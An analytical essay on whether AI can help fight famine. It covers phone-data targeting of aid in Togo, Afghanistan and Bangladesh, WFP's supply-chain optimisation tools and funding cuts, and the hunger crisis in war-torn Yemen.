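WFP said in November 2025 that it would need $13 billion to reach 110 million people in 2026, about a third of those it expected to be in Phase 3 or worse. Funding shortages hurt preparation as well as relief. In Haiti, Khorsandi reports, WFP ran so short of money that it lost its emergency stocks, which an agency needs to act on a forecast. Where WFP still had money and access in 2025, it pulled some communities back from Phase 5, even in Sudan and South Sudan.

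In October 2021 David Beasley, then head of the World Food Programme (WFP), asked billionaires for $6 billion to save 42 million people from starvation. CNN ran a headline stating that 2 percent of Elon Musk's wealth could solve world hunger. Futurism reported that Musk asked WFP to explain "exactly how $6B will solve world hunger" and offered to sell Tesla shares if it could do so.

Beasley answered that the money would not solve world hunger but would keep the 42 million alive. In November WFP published a $6.6 billion plan to help them for a year, with $3.5 billion for food and its delivery, $2 billion for cash and vouchers, and the rest for running the operation. That came to about $157 a person, or 43 cents a day.

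Musk did not fund the plan. He gave Tesla shares worth about $5.7 billion to charity that month, and later tax filings indicated that they had gone to his own foundation. In early 2025 he led the cost-cutting drive that helped dismantle USAID, the American government's aid agency, which had been the largest donor of food aid.

Musk was right that $6 billion would not end hunger, and the same people might have needed as much again the next year. His money also could not have opened the road to Tigray, which was under siege when he made his offer. But many of the 42 million lived in places that WFP could reach. The fortunes people are making from AI could help people like them sooner than anything AI invents. Restoring aid for the five gravest crises to its 2022 level would cost $3.1 billion a year.

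## Can AI get aid to the right people at lower cost?

An aid agency short of money can choose more carefully whom it helps, or spend less on buying and moving food. Governments and agencies already use AI for both. Aid workers call choosing recipients "targeting", and it can leave out people in need (an exclusion error) or give aid to people who don't need it (an inclusion error).

Governments in rich countries can look up people's incomes in tax records. In poor countries most people farm or work informally, so officials often send surveyors to every household. The surveyors note things they can check, such as the material of the roof, the number of children and whether there is a fridge, and a formula uses these to estimate the household's spending. Other programmes ask a village meeting to name the poorest families. Both methods usually take months, and neither is practical when a lockdown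 or a war stops people from travelling.

### Finding the poor from phone records

In April 2020, lockdowns put many people in Togo out of work, and the government needed a faster way to get aid to them. It launched Novissi, a programme that sent people about $20 a month by mobile phone. But it had no register of the poor, and the last census, from 2011, had not recorded wealth. The government first paid about 510,000 informal workers around the capital, Lomé, whom it identified from the voter register. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the government and the charity GiveDirectly then looked for the rural poor.

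The researchers started with a map of wealth based on satellite images. A model trained on places where surveyors had measured wealth estimated it elsewhere from visible signs such as roofs and roads. The map gave an estimate for every square of land 2.4 kilometres across. The researchers averaged these estimates within each canton, Togo's smallest administrative area, to identify the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons.

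They then had to rank the people inside those cantons. In September 2020 they surveyed 8,915 phone users by telephone and calculated a poverty score for each from the answers. Togo's two phone companies supplied records of how each person used their phone, and they trained a model to predict the poverty scores from those records. They could then use the model to score every other active subscriber in the area without interviewing them. The programme had enough money for 29 percent of people, which set the cutoff.

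The table shows the share of the poorest 29 percent that each method would have missed. The nationwide column comes from a simulation based on an earlier household survey.

| Method | Missed in the 100 poorest cantons | Missed nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
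| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Recent survey of every household | no data | 37% |

The phone method missed more than half of the people it was meant to reach. In the rural cantons, every other method available to the government missed even more, and the rule used in Lomé would have done worse than choosing people at random. Nationwide, the phone method was barely better than choosing by area, and paying farm workers would have worked slightly better. A complete and recent household survey would have been better still, so the AI was useful mainly because Togo didn't have one.

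### Algorithms, surveys and neighbours

Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2022), in *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*, tested the method in 80 very poor villages in Balkh province, Afghanistan. They checked whether phone records would have identified the same "ultra-poor" families that a government programme had already found through village meetings and home visits. Among 535 households with usable records, the phone model identified 42 percent of the ultra-poor, compared with 49 percent for an index of possessions and 45 percent for a survey of spending.

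These methods tended to make different mistakes, so combining them helped. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, gives the Afghan results on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Phone records alone scored 0.68, and phone records with survey data scored 0.78.

A newer study, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025), compared an algorithm using phone records, a formula using survey answers, and village meetings as ways to find the poorest households in Cox's Bazar, southern Bangladesh. GiveDirectly gave about $300 each to 22,000 households there and wanted to reach the poorest 21 percent. The researchers measured what 5,006 households spent and compared this with each method's choices. The survey formula found 52 percent of the poorest households, phone records found 32 percent and village meetings found 26 percent.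 A lottery would have found 21 percent. Adding phone data to the survey did not improve its accuracy this time.

The phone model may have done worse than in Togo because it covered a small area where most people were similarly poor. People at the village meetings may have been looking for something other than low spending. They were more likely than the algorithm to choose widows and widowers, perhaps because neighbours knew of troubles that a spending survey does not record.

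People were also 35 percentage points more likely to call the village meetings fair than the phone-based method. This is weak evidence against algorithms, because the researchers explained almost nothing about how the phone method worked, and the two sets of payments differed in size and timing. Still, an agency that can't explain how it chose recipients should expect complaints.

### Exclusion errors under a fixed budget

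Surveying a household cost $1.25 in Bangladesh and typically costs $4 elsewhere. Once a model that uses phone data is running, assessing another household costs almost nothing. A less accurate method can therefore feed more hungry people if it leaves more money for food.

Suppose a district has 10,000 households, of which 2,000 will go hungry without help. A ration for the season costs $50 a household, and the agency has $100,000. Assume that, as in Bangladesh, 52 percent of the households selected using the survey formula are in need, compared with 32 percent of those selected using the phone model.

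| Method | Spent on choosing | Rations left | Hungry households fed | Hungry households missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | $0 | 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 (80%) |
| Phone records | about $0 | 2,000 | 640 | 1,360 (68%) |
| Survey at $1.25 a household | $12,500 | 1,750 | 910 | 1,090 (55%) |
| Survey at $4 a household | $40,000 | 1,200 | 624 | 1,376 (69%) |

The cheap survey is clearly best. The $4 survey is much more accurate than the phone model but feeds slightly fewer hungry households, because it uses two fifths of the budget. The $4 survey would do a little better than the table shows if the agency gave its 1,200 rations to the households with the lowest scores. If donors halved the budget to $50,000, the $4 survey would leave money for only 200 rations and feed about 104 hungry households, while the phone model would feed 320.

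Aiken and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation that also counts how poor each recipient is. With surveys costing $4 each, phone targeting was the better choice for budgets below about $15 per household screened if it was as accurate as in Bangladesh, and below about $51 if it was as accurate as in Togo. Of 95 countries' cash assistance budgets, 66 were large enough that surveys were better under both assumptions, and 10 were small enough that phone targeting was better under both. Aid cuts push more programmes towards phone targeting, the cheaper method.

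The table also leaves out the value of food that goes to the wrong household. In the Afghan villages, 62 percent of the families who did not count as ultra-poor were still below the national poverty line. Giving aid to one of them by mistake does some good, although it may leave a hungrier family with nothing.

### Whom the model misses

A model that relies on phone data cannot score someone who doesn't use a phone. In the Afghan villages, 72 percent of ultra-poor households owned a phone, compared with 88 percent of the others. Targeting stayed about as accurate as with the index of possessions if an agency served phoneless households first, but was barely better than a lottery if it served them last. However, serving them first gives people a reason to hide their phones. It also wouldn't have worked in Cox's Bazar, where the few households without phones were no poorer than the rest.

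Even people with phones can drop out before the model is used to select recipients. In rural Togo, only about 40 percent of eligible voters tried to register for Novissi, and 72 percent of those succeeded, after an average of four attempts. Even a perfect algorithm could therefore have reached fewer than three in ten eligible voters. Women were at a disadvantage because only 33 percent of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71 percent of men. An AI assistant that talked people through registration in their own language might have helped as much as a more accurate model, but only for people who had heard of the programme and had or could borrow a phone.

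People who have just fled their homes are especially easy to miss, because some have lost their phones and others have bought a new SIM card with no history. In Togo, 27 percent of registrations matched no usable phone record, probably because the cards were new or rarely used. The share would presumably be higher in a camp of people who had left home the week before.

A model can also estimate someone's past circumstances correctly but miss that they are now hungry, because its data are out of date. Household surveys have the same problem. Officials took boats from Bengali fishermen in 1942, and a fisherman who lost his would have looked comfortable in records from 1941. In Togo, using a model or phone records that were about 18 months out of date reduced precision by 10 to 14 percent, nearly as much as the phone method had gained over choosing recipients by area.

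Aiken and colleagues suggest training a model to detect sudden falls in spending, which might show up quickly in phone use. This could make phone data much more useful in a famine, because surveyors may take months to return to a village. But the researchers would need to interview some people soon after the shock to get labels for training the model. They would also have to distinguish a family that stopped calling because it had no money from one whose local phone mast had lost power.

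Some people will try to cheat. If a programme paid those who spent least on calls, people could qualify by spending less or using a second phone. A model that uses hundreds of measures is harder to cheat, but also harder to explain to someone who wants to know why her neighbour got money and she didn't.

Phone records also reveal whom people call and where they go. In Bangladesh, the researchers asked for consent and gave the phone companies code to run on their own computers, so nobody on the research team saw the raw records. Other programmes could copy this, but asking everyone for consent in person would cost nearly as much as surveying them, which would remove the method's main advantage.

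In a war, a list of aid recipients can endanger the people on it. An armed group that gets hold of the list could use it to find families from a rival area or demand a share of each payment. The danger can also outlast the government that made the list, as it did in Afghanistan when the Taliban took power in 2021. People may therefore have good reason to refuse to register. In Yemen, a dispute over biometric data held up food aid in 2019. An agency can reduce the risk by collecting less information and deleting it sooner, but it will then know less about whom it has missed.

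### When nearly everyone is hungry

Targeting matters less as more people need help. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 households are now starving and the agency still has 2,000 rations. A lottery would feed 1,800 starving households, and perfect targeting would feed 2,000. When only 2,000 were hungry, perfect targeting would have fed five times as many as a lottery. A survey at $4 a household would now feed fewer starving households than a lottery, because it would leave only 1,200 rations.

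The agency should then feed everyone it can reach in the worst places and reserve individual targeting for people close to death, whom health workers have to identify in person. But an area can be in Famine when only a fifth of its households have an extreme lack of food, so good targeting may still save lives in some famines. Targeting helps least in a besieged town or a camp where almost nobody has food.

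Even an agency that feeds everyone needs a list of recipients, so that nobody collects twice while others go without. WFP's largest saving in 2025, $66.4 million, came from removing duplicate records in the Palestinian territories, according to its *Supplemental reporting on efficiency gains in 2025*. Families there kept moving, and several agencies would register the same person in different places. Letting people register themselves, mainly in the Palestinian territories and Sudan, also cut the average cost of a record from $12 to 50 cents.

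Estimates of such savings vary widely. In Ukraine, dozens of agencies have used a WFP system called Building Blocks to spot people receiving the same aid twice. An independent evaluation of WFP's supply chain, published by WFP (2025), puts the savings at $67 million, while IPS News reports $337 million. Savings are hard to estimate partly because it is hard to decide what counts as one. If two agencies each gave a family half of what it needed, cutting one agency's aid as a duplicate would save money but leave the family without enough.

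### The cheapest way to feed a camp

After choosing whom to feed, an agency has to decide what to send them and how. WFP might buy wheat in one country and beans in another, ship them to either of two ports and store them in any of several warehouses. The cheapest food can be a bad choice if it is expensive to transport, as can the cheapest port if the road from it is poor.

*The Nutritious Supply Chain* (Peters, Silva and colleagues, 2021) describes the mathematical model behind Optimus, WFP's tool for planning these choices together. Planners used to look for the cheapest way to deliver a fixed ration. The model starts from the nutrients people need, so it can also change the ration. It chooses the foods, suppliers and routes for each month, and whether to deliver food or give people vouchers to buy it locally.

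In a simplified version, the model minimises

total cost = Σ (price per tonne × tonnes bought) + Σ (transport cost per tonne × tonnes moved).

The first sum covers every food and supplier, and the second covers every food and each stage of its journey. The plan must also meet several constraints:

- At each port or warehouse, the amount of each food going out equals the amount coming in.
- At each camp, the tonnes of each food arriving equal people × days × grams per person per day ÷ 1,000,000.
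- For each nutrient, Σ (amount per gram of food × grams in the daily ration) is at least what a person needs.
- No quantity is negative, and no port or road carries more than it can handle.

As an invented example, suppose each person needs 2,100 calories and 60 grams of protein a day. Maize costs $600 a tonne delivered and beans cost $1,200. Both have 3.5 calories a gram, but maize is 8 percent protein and beans are 20 percent. An agency has been sending each person 400 grams of maize and 200 grams of beans a day, which costs 48 cents. The model would find that 500 grams of maize and 100 grams of beans meet both needs exactly for 42 cents. Maize alone would cost more, at 45 cents, because it would take 750 grams to provide enough protein.

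In a camp of 100,000 people, the new ration would save $180,000 a month, enough to feed another 14,000 people. Choosing a real ration is a much larger problem. The version in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) has 25 foods, including wheat flour, milk, salt and sugar, and requires the ration to be palatable, because a nutritious ration doesn't help people who won't eat it.

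Palatability is hard to write as a formula, so researchers have used machine learning to predict it from the mix of foods in a ration. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) reports that, in tests on artificial data, enforcing a palatability requirement more strictly made the ration 11 percent more palatable and only 2.5 percent more expensive.

WFP used the Optimus model to cut the cost of its operation in Iraq by 12 percent without reducing the nutritional value of the food. It also used the model to plan an expansion in Yemen from three million people to six million, and to find suppliers during the El Niño drought of 2016. Good planning can also justify spending more. In Bangladesh, an Optimus analysis showed that refugees' diets needed fortified cereals, and donors agreed to pay each person another 50 cents a month, WFP reports.

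More capable AI may not improve the calculation very much. *FLARE* (2026), which uses language models to check planning models, describes the basic WFP problem as a linear program, a type of problem computers can solve efficiently. Once a computer has found the cheapest plan for given prices, routes and needs, more capable AI can't find a cheaper one under the same constraints. But it could supply better information, such as next month's maize price or which road is about to flood. It could also write and maintain a planning model for a small country office that has no mathematician.

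### Savings and budget cuts

A newer WFP tool, SCOUT, plans where and when to buy and store food across whole regions. WFP says it saved $2 million in 2024, by replanning the supply of a single commodity in West Africa, and $4.2 million in 2025. The agency expects it to save more than $25 million a year once it is widely used. A third tool, Route the Meals, plans deliveries to schools and remote places. WFP says the tool's first three pilots saved $373,000.

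WFP's funding fell from $14.2 billion in 2022 to $9.8 billion in 2024. The table compares this fall with the savings by converting each sum into the number of people it could help for a year. It uses $118 per person, the average cost that Khorsandi reported from WFP's 2026 plan.

| | Amount | Share of 2024 funding | People helped for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT's savings in 2025 | $4.2 million | 0.04% | 36,000 |
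| Expected yearly savings from SCOUT in wide use | $25 million | 0.3% | 210,000 |
| All of WFP's efficiency gains in 2025 | $235.6 million | 2.4% | 2 million |
| Fall in yearly funding, 2022 to 2024 | $4.4 billion | 45% | 37 million |

Helping another 36,000 people is a very good return on a piece of software. But the fall in funding is about a thousand times SCOUT's 2025 savings, and nearly 19 times all of WFP's efficiency gains that year.

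The savings could grow, but WFP is unlikely to cut all its costs by the 12 percent it saved in Iraq. Some operations already use Optimus, and much of the budget goes on things, such as cash for families, that a better choice of food or route can't make cheaper. A 12 percent cut to all costs would save nearly $1.2 billion a year on WFP's 2024 budget, or about a quarter of the lost funding.

Most of the savings in 2025 came from simpler changes. WFP saved $27.9 million through better transport contracts and management of trucks and warehouses, and $9.6 million by getting better exchange rates in South Sudan. A new road there between the towns of Bor and Ayod cut a lorry's journey from more than two days to about five hours. Using the road instead of flights saved $10.5 million in a year, more than SCOUT had saved in two. None of WFP's ten largest savings came from an AI purchasing tool.

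AI agents could probably help with some of this work too, such as comparing truck contracts or checking invoices. They might also help with a problem the independent evaluation found. WFP has so many poorly connected planning tools that country offices often keep their own spreadsheets and have to reconcile the records by hand. The evaluators also thought it was too early for full evidence of what the newer tools save.

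### Planning can't open a road

SCOUT has cut the time WFP needs to plan an emergency supply chain from two weeks to one day. In 2023, this kind of quick replanning helped avoid a month-long break in nutrition support for 270,000 people in West Africa. Thirteen days can matter a great deal to a starving child, and AI can clearly shorten delays caused by slow analysis or poor coordination.

Buying and shipping the food usually takes much longer than planning. Country offices wait about 143 days on average for food ordered the usual way, but 49 days for food from WFP's Global Commodity Management Facility, which buys food before a particular country has the money to pay for it. Using the facility saves about seven times as many days as SCOUT's faster planning. Forecasts and planning tools help the facility decide what to buy and where to store it, but somebody has to advance the money.

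A lorry may be waiting for a permit because a cargo list is wrong or a customs form is missing, and AI could correct the paperwork in minutes. Or it may be waiting because an official wants to keep the food out, and he can always ask for another form. An agency can often tell which by comparing how long convoys with complete and incomplete papers wait. If both wait equally long, better paperwork will not help.

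When fuel is short, better routes and fuller lorries reduce the diesel a convoy needs, but a government that restricts a region's fuel, as Ethiopia's did in Tigray in 2021, can reduce the supply further. Insecurity also makes deliveries slower and more expensive. A model that tracks fighting can help planners choose a safer road or a better day to travel, if there is another road and the drivers are willing to go.

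When every crossing is closed, as has happened in Gaza, no delivery plan can meet the constraints, and more computing power can't change that. Airdrops may add a route, but they are expensive and carry little food.

Planning can do more before the crossing closes, by working out how much food to move in and which warehouses looters are least likely to reach. But the agency then needs money to buy food before anyone asks for it. Seventy-one percent of the grants WFP receives last less than two years, so country offices struggle to build up stocks or buy in advance. Even if a planning tool correctly recommends buying maize at harvest time, when it is cheap, the office can't do so if the donor's money arrives six months later.

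## Which causes of hunger in Yemen could AI have touched?

Yemen imports about 85 percent of its food, according to FEWS NET's *Seasonal gains insufficient to improve Emergency (IPC Phase 4) outcomes* (2026), and the IPC (2026) estimates that its farms meet 25 to 30 percent of its needs. Even if AI-bred seeds and better farm advice raised every harvest by a third, Yemen would grow no more than 40 percent of the food it needs. The extra crops would help, because about 60 percent of households depend at least partly on farming. But most food would still arrive through ports, lorries and shops, and people would need money to buy it.

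The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement from the north, seized the capital, Sana'a, in 2014. In March 2015 a Saudi-led coalition entered the war on the side of the internationally recognised government. The Houthis hold much of the north and west, where most Yemenis live, and the government runs the south and east from the port of Aden.

### Ports, farms and fishing boats

Hodeidah, on the Red Sea, is the main port for the Houthi-held north. Coalition air strikes wrecked its cranes in August 2015, so ships took longer to unload. WFP's *World Food Programme to consider suspension of aid in Houthi-controlled areas* describes how the coalition delayed replacement cranes in 2017 and blockaded the port. WFP protested publicly, and the coalition eventually let the cranes in and reopened the port to aid.

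The coalition said it was trying to stop weapons from reaching the Houthis. AI could have helped by comparing cargo lists with ships' routes and past shipments, so that inspectors could clear low-risk food ships sooner. Importers pay for each day a ship waits, so this would have made food a little cheaper. But the coalition also held fuel ships that UN inspectors had already cleared, so doubts about cargo were not the only reason for the delays. Since late 2024, fighting between Israel and the Houthis has further damaged the Red Sea ports.

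The war also destroyed Yemenis' own means of producing food. Alex de Waal's *What Mass Starvation Tells Us about World Peace* lists farms, fishing boats, markets and wells destroyed by the coalition's campaign. Fishermen lost their boats, as in Bengal, and mines and unexploded bombs still keep some farmers off their land. AI can find damaged fields in satellite images and help clearance teams decide where to start. It could also provide warnings of floods, which affected more than 100,000 people in March and April 2026 and moved landmines.

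### Two central banks

For the first 18 months of the war, the central bank in Sana'a kept paying public employees on both sides of the front line. In September 2016 the government moved the bank's headquarters to Aden, accusing the Houthis of spending the bank's reserves on the war. The Houthis kept the Sana'a office running, so Yemen now has two rival central banks.

Most public employees in the north stopped getting regular pay. WFP (2019) told its board that most of Yemen's 1.2 million civil servants had received irregular salaries, or almost nothing, for two years. If each supported a household of seven, about the national average, this affected up to 8.4 million people. In Sen's terms an unpaid salary is a violation, since the employee still has a legal right to the money. Software could have removed fictitious employees from the payroll and sent the rest their pay by phone, but the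 two authorities would first have had to agree on whose revenue would pay the salaries.

Before the war a dollar cost about 215 rials. In Aden it cost around 2,800 by July 2025, when the central bank there tightened its controls, and about 1,550 in mid-2026. A salary of 60,000 rials a month was worth about $280 before the war, $21 in July 2025 and $39 in mid-2026. In the north the Houthis banned banknotes printed by the Aden bank, so worn old notes are the only cash there. This has kept the rial much stronger but leaves people with little money to spend.

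The rial's recovery in the south helped families only to a limited extent. Food prices fell only in some places, according to the IPC, and FEWS NET found that daily wages in rials fell too. Cash was also scarce, because people who distrusted the banks kept their notes at home.

### Fuel and taxes

Expensive fuel raises the cost of moving food and of pumping water to grow it. Oil was Yemen's main source of foreign currency until October 2022, when the Houthis began blocking the government's exports. In 2026, shipping surcharges and war-risk insurance made imported fuel even more expensive. Between April and May, fuel imports at the Houthi ports fell by 86 percent and food imports by 43 percent.

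Both authorities have also raised taxes to make up for lost revenue. FEWS NET describes the Houthis' taxes as heavy, and in June 2026 it received reports of new fees on small businesses, higher commercial electricity rates, and limits on begging and street trading. The government put new fees on imported wheat flour. Traders who cross the front line may pay twice, and they also face checkpoints. A routing tool could find the cheapest road, but officials set the tolls and could raise them on that road if enough lorries used it.

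### Food that families could not afford

Food and fuel remained on sale in towns and villages in June 2026, despite the fall in imports. Aid agencies measure what people can afford with a "minimum food basket", which is a month's supply for a household of seven:

- 75 kilograms of wheat flour
- 10 kilograms of beans
- 8 litres of vegetable oil
- 2.5 kilograms of sugar
- 1 kilogram of salt

This provides about 1,676 calories per person a day, 80 to 85 percent of the minimum people need. In Houthi areas other than the central highlands, the head of a poor household could typically find 5 to 10 days of paid work a month outside farming. FEWS NET estimated that this work would pay for 40 to 80 percent of the basket in most governorates (provinces). The table extends that estimate to other amounts of work, assuming the family has one earner and spends all its income on food.

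| Days of work in a month | Share of basket | Calories per person a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 670 |
| 10 | 80% | 1,340 |
| 12.5 | 100% | 1,676 |
| 15.5 | 124% | 2,080 |

Most families must have other sources of food or income, such as a second earner, a loan or a relative abroad, because they could not survive on these amounts. The table still shows how much depends on work. If every price fell by a fifth, a labourer with five days' work could buy half of the basket instead of 40 percent. With two extra days of work at the old prices, he could buy more than half.

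This is a trade entitlement failure of the kind Sen described. De Waal noted in the late 2010s that traders were bringing food across the front lines to towns where ordinary people could not afford it. Supply still matters, because the shops would eventually empty if imports kept falling as they did in May 2026.

AI is useful in Yemen for tracking imports and prices remotely. FEWS NET had trouble collecting prices in Houthi areas in 2026, so estimates like the World Bank's would supply missing data.

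### Why so much hunger did not count as famine

Researchers at the University of Denver, working for the UN Development Programme, estimated that the war had caused about 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021. They attributed nearly 60 percent of these deaths, about 226,000, to indirect causes such as hunger, disease and lack of medical care. Yet the IPC did not classify any part of Yemen as in Famine during those years.

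Part of the explanation is that the average death rate was far below the threshold for Famine, which is 2 deaths per 10,000 people a day. The 226,000 deaths over nearly seven years come to about 91 a day in a population of 30 million, or 0.03 per 10,000. Many of these deaths must have clustered in certain places and months, but a long, scattered disaster can kill far more people than a short famine without reaching the threshold anywhere.

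The people in Phase 5 were also spread out. WFP's 2019 briefing put 238,000 people in that phase, the first recorded in Yemen, across 45 districts, or about 5,300 per district. Yemen's 333 districts then had an average population of about 90,000, so about 6 percent of people in a district of average size would have been in Phase 5, well short of the required 20 percent. Aid also prevented some deaths. WFP called its food "key in preventing famine". It had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because it was feeding millions of people.

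The other part of the explanation is missing data. ACAPS, a group that analyses humanitarian crises, notes that some IPC analyses in 2020 covered only 133 of Yemen's 333 districts, and that not all IPC data on the country is public. According to Sawt Beirut, WFP once had to postpone its yearly food survey in Houthi areas because the authorities had not agreed to it. Agencies also need permission to measure malnutrition and deaths, so an authority that expects unwelcome results can block the measurements.

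Politics may also affect the judgement in less obvious ways. Governments take part in IPC analyses alongside aid agencies, and Yemen has two rival governments. An authority may want a high count of hungry people to attract aid, but not a finding of famine that people could blame on it. It is hard to know how much such motives changed any particular classification.

The gap remained in 2026. In January the International Rescue Committee (2026) warned that IPC analysts expected pockets of famine in four districts within two months, affecting more than 40,000 people. Yemen Monitor's *Yemen Tops the List of Countries Most Affected by Food Insecurity* gives a similar number of people in Phase 5 and places them in Houthi areas. In May the IPC found nobody in Phase 5, but its analysis covered only the 10.5 million people in government areas. For the north, FEWS NET had anecdotal reports of displaced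 families who went days without food, ate expired food or scavenged.

AI could narrow this gap. ACAPS's *Yemen Joint Monitoring Report* (2026) used a model to estimate that 14 million people lived in areas at risk of Phase 4 or worse in November 2025, 7.6 million of them in Houthi-held governorates. The model covers both sides of the front line, unlike the IPC's 2026 analysis. But the estimate counts everyone in an at-risk area, including those who eat well, so it cannot show how many people are starving.

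Software trained on clinic records could easily treat a fall in admissions as a fall in malnutrition. Admissions for child malnutrition were lower in 2025 and 2026 than in the two years before, but FEWS NET warns that the cause may be closed clinics, missing supplies or parents who could not afford the journey.

Phone interviews are more promising. WFP already used them in Yemen, and it kept monitoring diets in the north long after it had stopped handing out food there. In April 2026, this monitoring found that 33 percent of people in the north had a poor diet. AI interviewers could extend these surveys cheaply and ask about recent deaths, although people might not answer honestly if they thought the authorities were listening.

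### The dispute over fingerprints

In 2018, WFP investigated after more and more food aid appeared for sale in Sana'a's markets. Its monitors photographed lorries taking food away from distribution centres, and in December WFP reported that local officials had manipulated recipient lists and that distribution records had been falsified. The local partner that ran the centres belonged to the Houthi education ministry.

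According to WFP's briefing the following month, in August and September 2018 about 1,200 tonnes of food from seven centres in Sana'a may have gone to people who were not on the lists, some of it through sales. That was enough to give 40,000 people half a kilogram of food a day for two months. Of the listed recipients there who answered WFP's questions, 60 percent had received nothing. In the northern governorate of Saada, people served by the same partner were getting a third of their ration.

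The 1,200 tonnes were less than 1 percent of the food WFP typically distributed in Yemen over two months that year. But monitors had visited only a third of distribution points in 2018, so nobody knew how much was missing elsewhere.

WFP asked the Houthis to let it choose recipients itself and register them by fingerprint, iris scan or photograph. The system would detect anyone who tried to register twice or collect another family's food. It could also reveal missing stock if, for example, a warehouse sent out food for 1,000 families but only 400 had scanned their fingers. It would not stop armed men from taking food from families after they had collected it.

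The Houthis seemed to agree. By 7 January 2019, according to WFP, they had banned the sale of food aid, and the body that supervised aid agencies had publicly approved biometric registration. But in early April, Houthi leaders asked WFP to stop registering people. Biometric Update's *Yemen rebel leaders say data control issues caused biometric dispute* reports that the leaders had realised registration bypassed the Social Welfare Fund, an agency in Sana'a that worked with foreign aid groups. They also argued that Yemeni law did not allow a UN agency to control the data, according to Devex's *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen*.

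Their objection may have been sincere rather than a cover for theft. Coalition aircraft had been bombing Houthi territory for four years, and a foreign agency was asking to record the identities of millions of people there. Even a government at peace might object to an outside body holding such a list. But officials had power over hungry people because they decided who got food, and they could also have refused the new system because it would have taken much of that power away.

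In June WFP stopped giving food to 850,000 people in the city of Sana'a but kept treating malnourished children and mothers, according to WFP's *World Food Programme begins partial suspension of aid in Yemen*. Whether this was justified depends on how much food was going missing and whether the new system would work. Suppose 60 percent of the 850,000 had been getting nothing, as at the seven centres. The suspension then took food from the other 340,000 for two months. A system that restored food to the 510,000 who had been getting nothing would have made up for that within about six weeks of starting.

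The Houthis signed an agreement on 3 August 2019. WFP's *World Food Programme welcomes progress on key accountability measures* (2019) announced that food aid would return to Sana'a and that WFP would register 9 million people in Houthi areas, with cash payments to follow. Biometric Update's *WFP biometric aid delivery system still not launched in Yemen* reports that the biometric system was still not running in those areas by February 2020. The National's *WFP* later described a "new chapter" when the Houthis accepted biometric checks for 150,000 people, less than 2 percent of the 9 million in the agreement.

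WFP was using the same kind of system in government areas, where it registered more than 1.6 million people, according to PRIO's *Humanitarian Biometrics in Yemen*. So the technology worked in Yemen when the authorities allowed it. Better face recognition or fraud detection would not have got it into the north any faster, and a more powerful system might have worried the Houthis more. A design that kept the data inside Yemen, or let both sides check the list without either owning it, might have answered the legal objection. But officials might still have refused, because it would have left them with less control over the food.

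### From a dispute to a shutdown

The next dispute was over money. WFP fed about 13 million Yemenis until donors began cutting funds in 2022. In December 2023, WFP announced that it was stopping general food distributions in Houthi areas after nearly a year of talks without a deal to cut the number of recipients there from 9.5 million to 6.5 million. Its stocks in the north were almost gone. Twenty-two aid groups warned in a statement published by the International Rescue Committee (2023) that restarting distributions would take at least four months even if the two sides agreed at once.

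In 2024 severe food deprivation reached the highest level WFP had recorded in parts of the north, according to the Associated Press' *Hunger grips Yemen even more*. Poor diets were also at historic highs in the south, where aid had continued on smaller rations, so the pause in aid to the north cannot explain all of the worsening hunger.

Choosing recipients more carefully helped restart aid. WFP tested a new way of selecting people in the north, and more than a million there received food in late 2024, according to CERF, the UN's emergency fund. An internal WFP audit describes progress on nationwide registration. This is the best evidence from the north that technical work can make an agreement easier, since both sides can use a trusted list to decide who loses aid when there is less to share.

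The Houthis began detaining large numbers of UN and charity workers in June 2024, accusing some of spying, and detained more in 2025. WFP last distributed food in Houthi areas in late August 2025, according to FEWS NET's *Yemen Key Message Update November 2025* (2025). At the end of November 2026 the Houthis still held 70 UN staff, 37 of them from WFP, and at least two UN employees had died in detention.

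These arrests also limit what AI can do from a distance. A system that gathers prices, phone survey answers and satellite images about a town could look like espionage to the people who control the town, and they can arrest the local employee who checks its results.

Donor governments made the hunger worse. Jan Egeland, who heads the Norwegian Refugee Council, said in Al-Monitor's *'Millions starving' in Yemen's north, NGO head tells AFP* (2026) that some charities had left the north for fear of breaking sanctions on the Houthis. Other charities suddenly lost their funding when countries including the United States and Germany cut aid. Egeland thinks only the World Food Programme could feed everyone in the north who needs food.

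In government areas, a shortage of money limits aid more than a lack of access does. WFP planned to help 3.4 million people there in late 2025 but only 1.7 million in 2026, with a quarter to half of the food they needed. The IPC projected that 1.8 million people there would be in Phase 4 by the end of the year. AI could therefore help direct most of the aid to the people in the worst condition, but not in the north, where WFP has no rations to distribute.

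### The war returns

Fighting between the Houthis and government forces escalated sharply in September 2026. FEWS NET had assumed in its June forecast that the informal truce would hold until January. This was reasonable, since deaths and violent events had fallen by about 30 percent over the previous year. A model trained on those trends would probably have predicted the same.

By late November more than 370,000 people had fled their homes, and Houthi forces were reportedly approaching Aden, according to Global Issues' *Yemen* (2026). About a million people were living in five encircled government-held districts of Taiz, in the south-west. Lorries struggled to get in, and transport costs made food harder to afford. Medical teams found acute malnutrition in about one in five of the displaced children they screened, and in up to one in three in Aden.

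WFP said in November that 5.4 million people in government-held areas faced crisis-level hunger or worse. The IPC had published the same figure in May, using information from before 20 April, when it did not expect a war on this scale. The number is probably higher now. AI could help most quickly by combining new prices, displacement counts and phone interviews into a provisional weekly estimate until analysts can do a full assessment.

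Technology can also help deliver cash. WFP had reached more than 218,000 people in the encircled districts with cash, emergency meals and nutrition support. Phone payments can cross front lines that lorries can't, and software can check for duplicates and adjust the amount as prices change. Cash works as long as traders can still bring in food, even at high cost. Phone payments also need a working network and someone willing to exchange the balance for food or banknotes. Both sides have used money as a weapon, and FEWS NET lists bans on banknotes and payment apps among their methods.

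WFP needed $314 million to keep its Yemen operations running until May 2027. Global Issues' *Yemen war* (2026) reports that Tom Fletcher, the UN's aid chief, travelled to Yemen in November to ask for access to civilians, especially in Taiz, and for the release of the detained staff.

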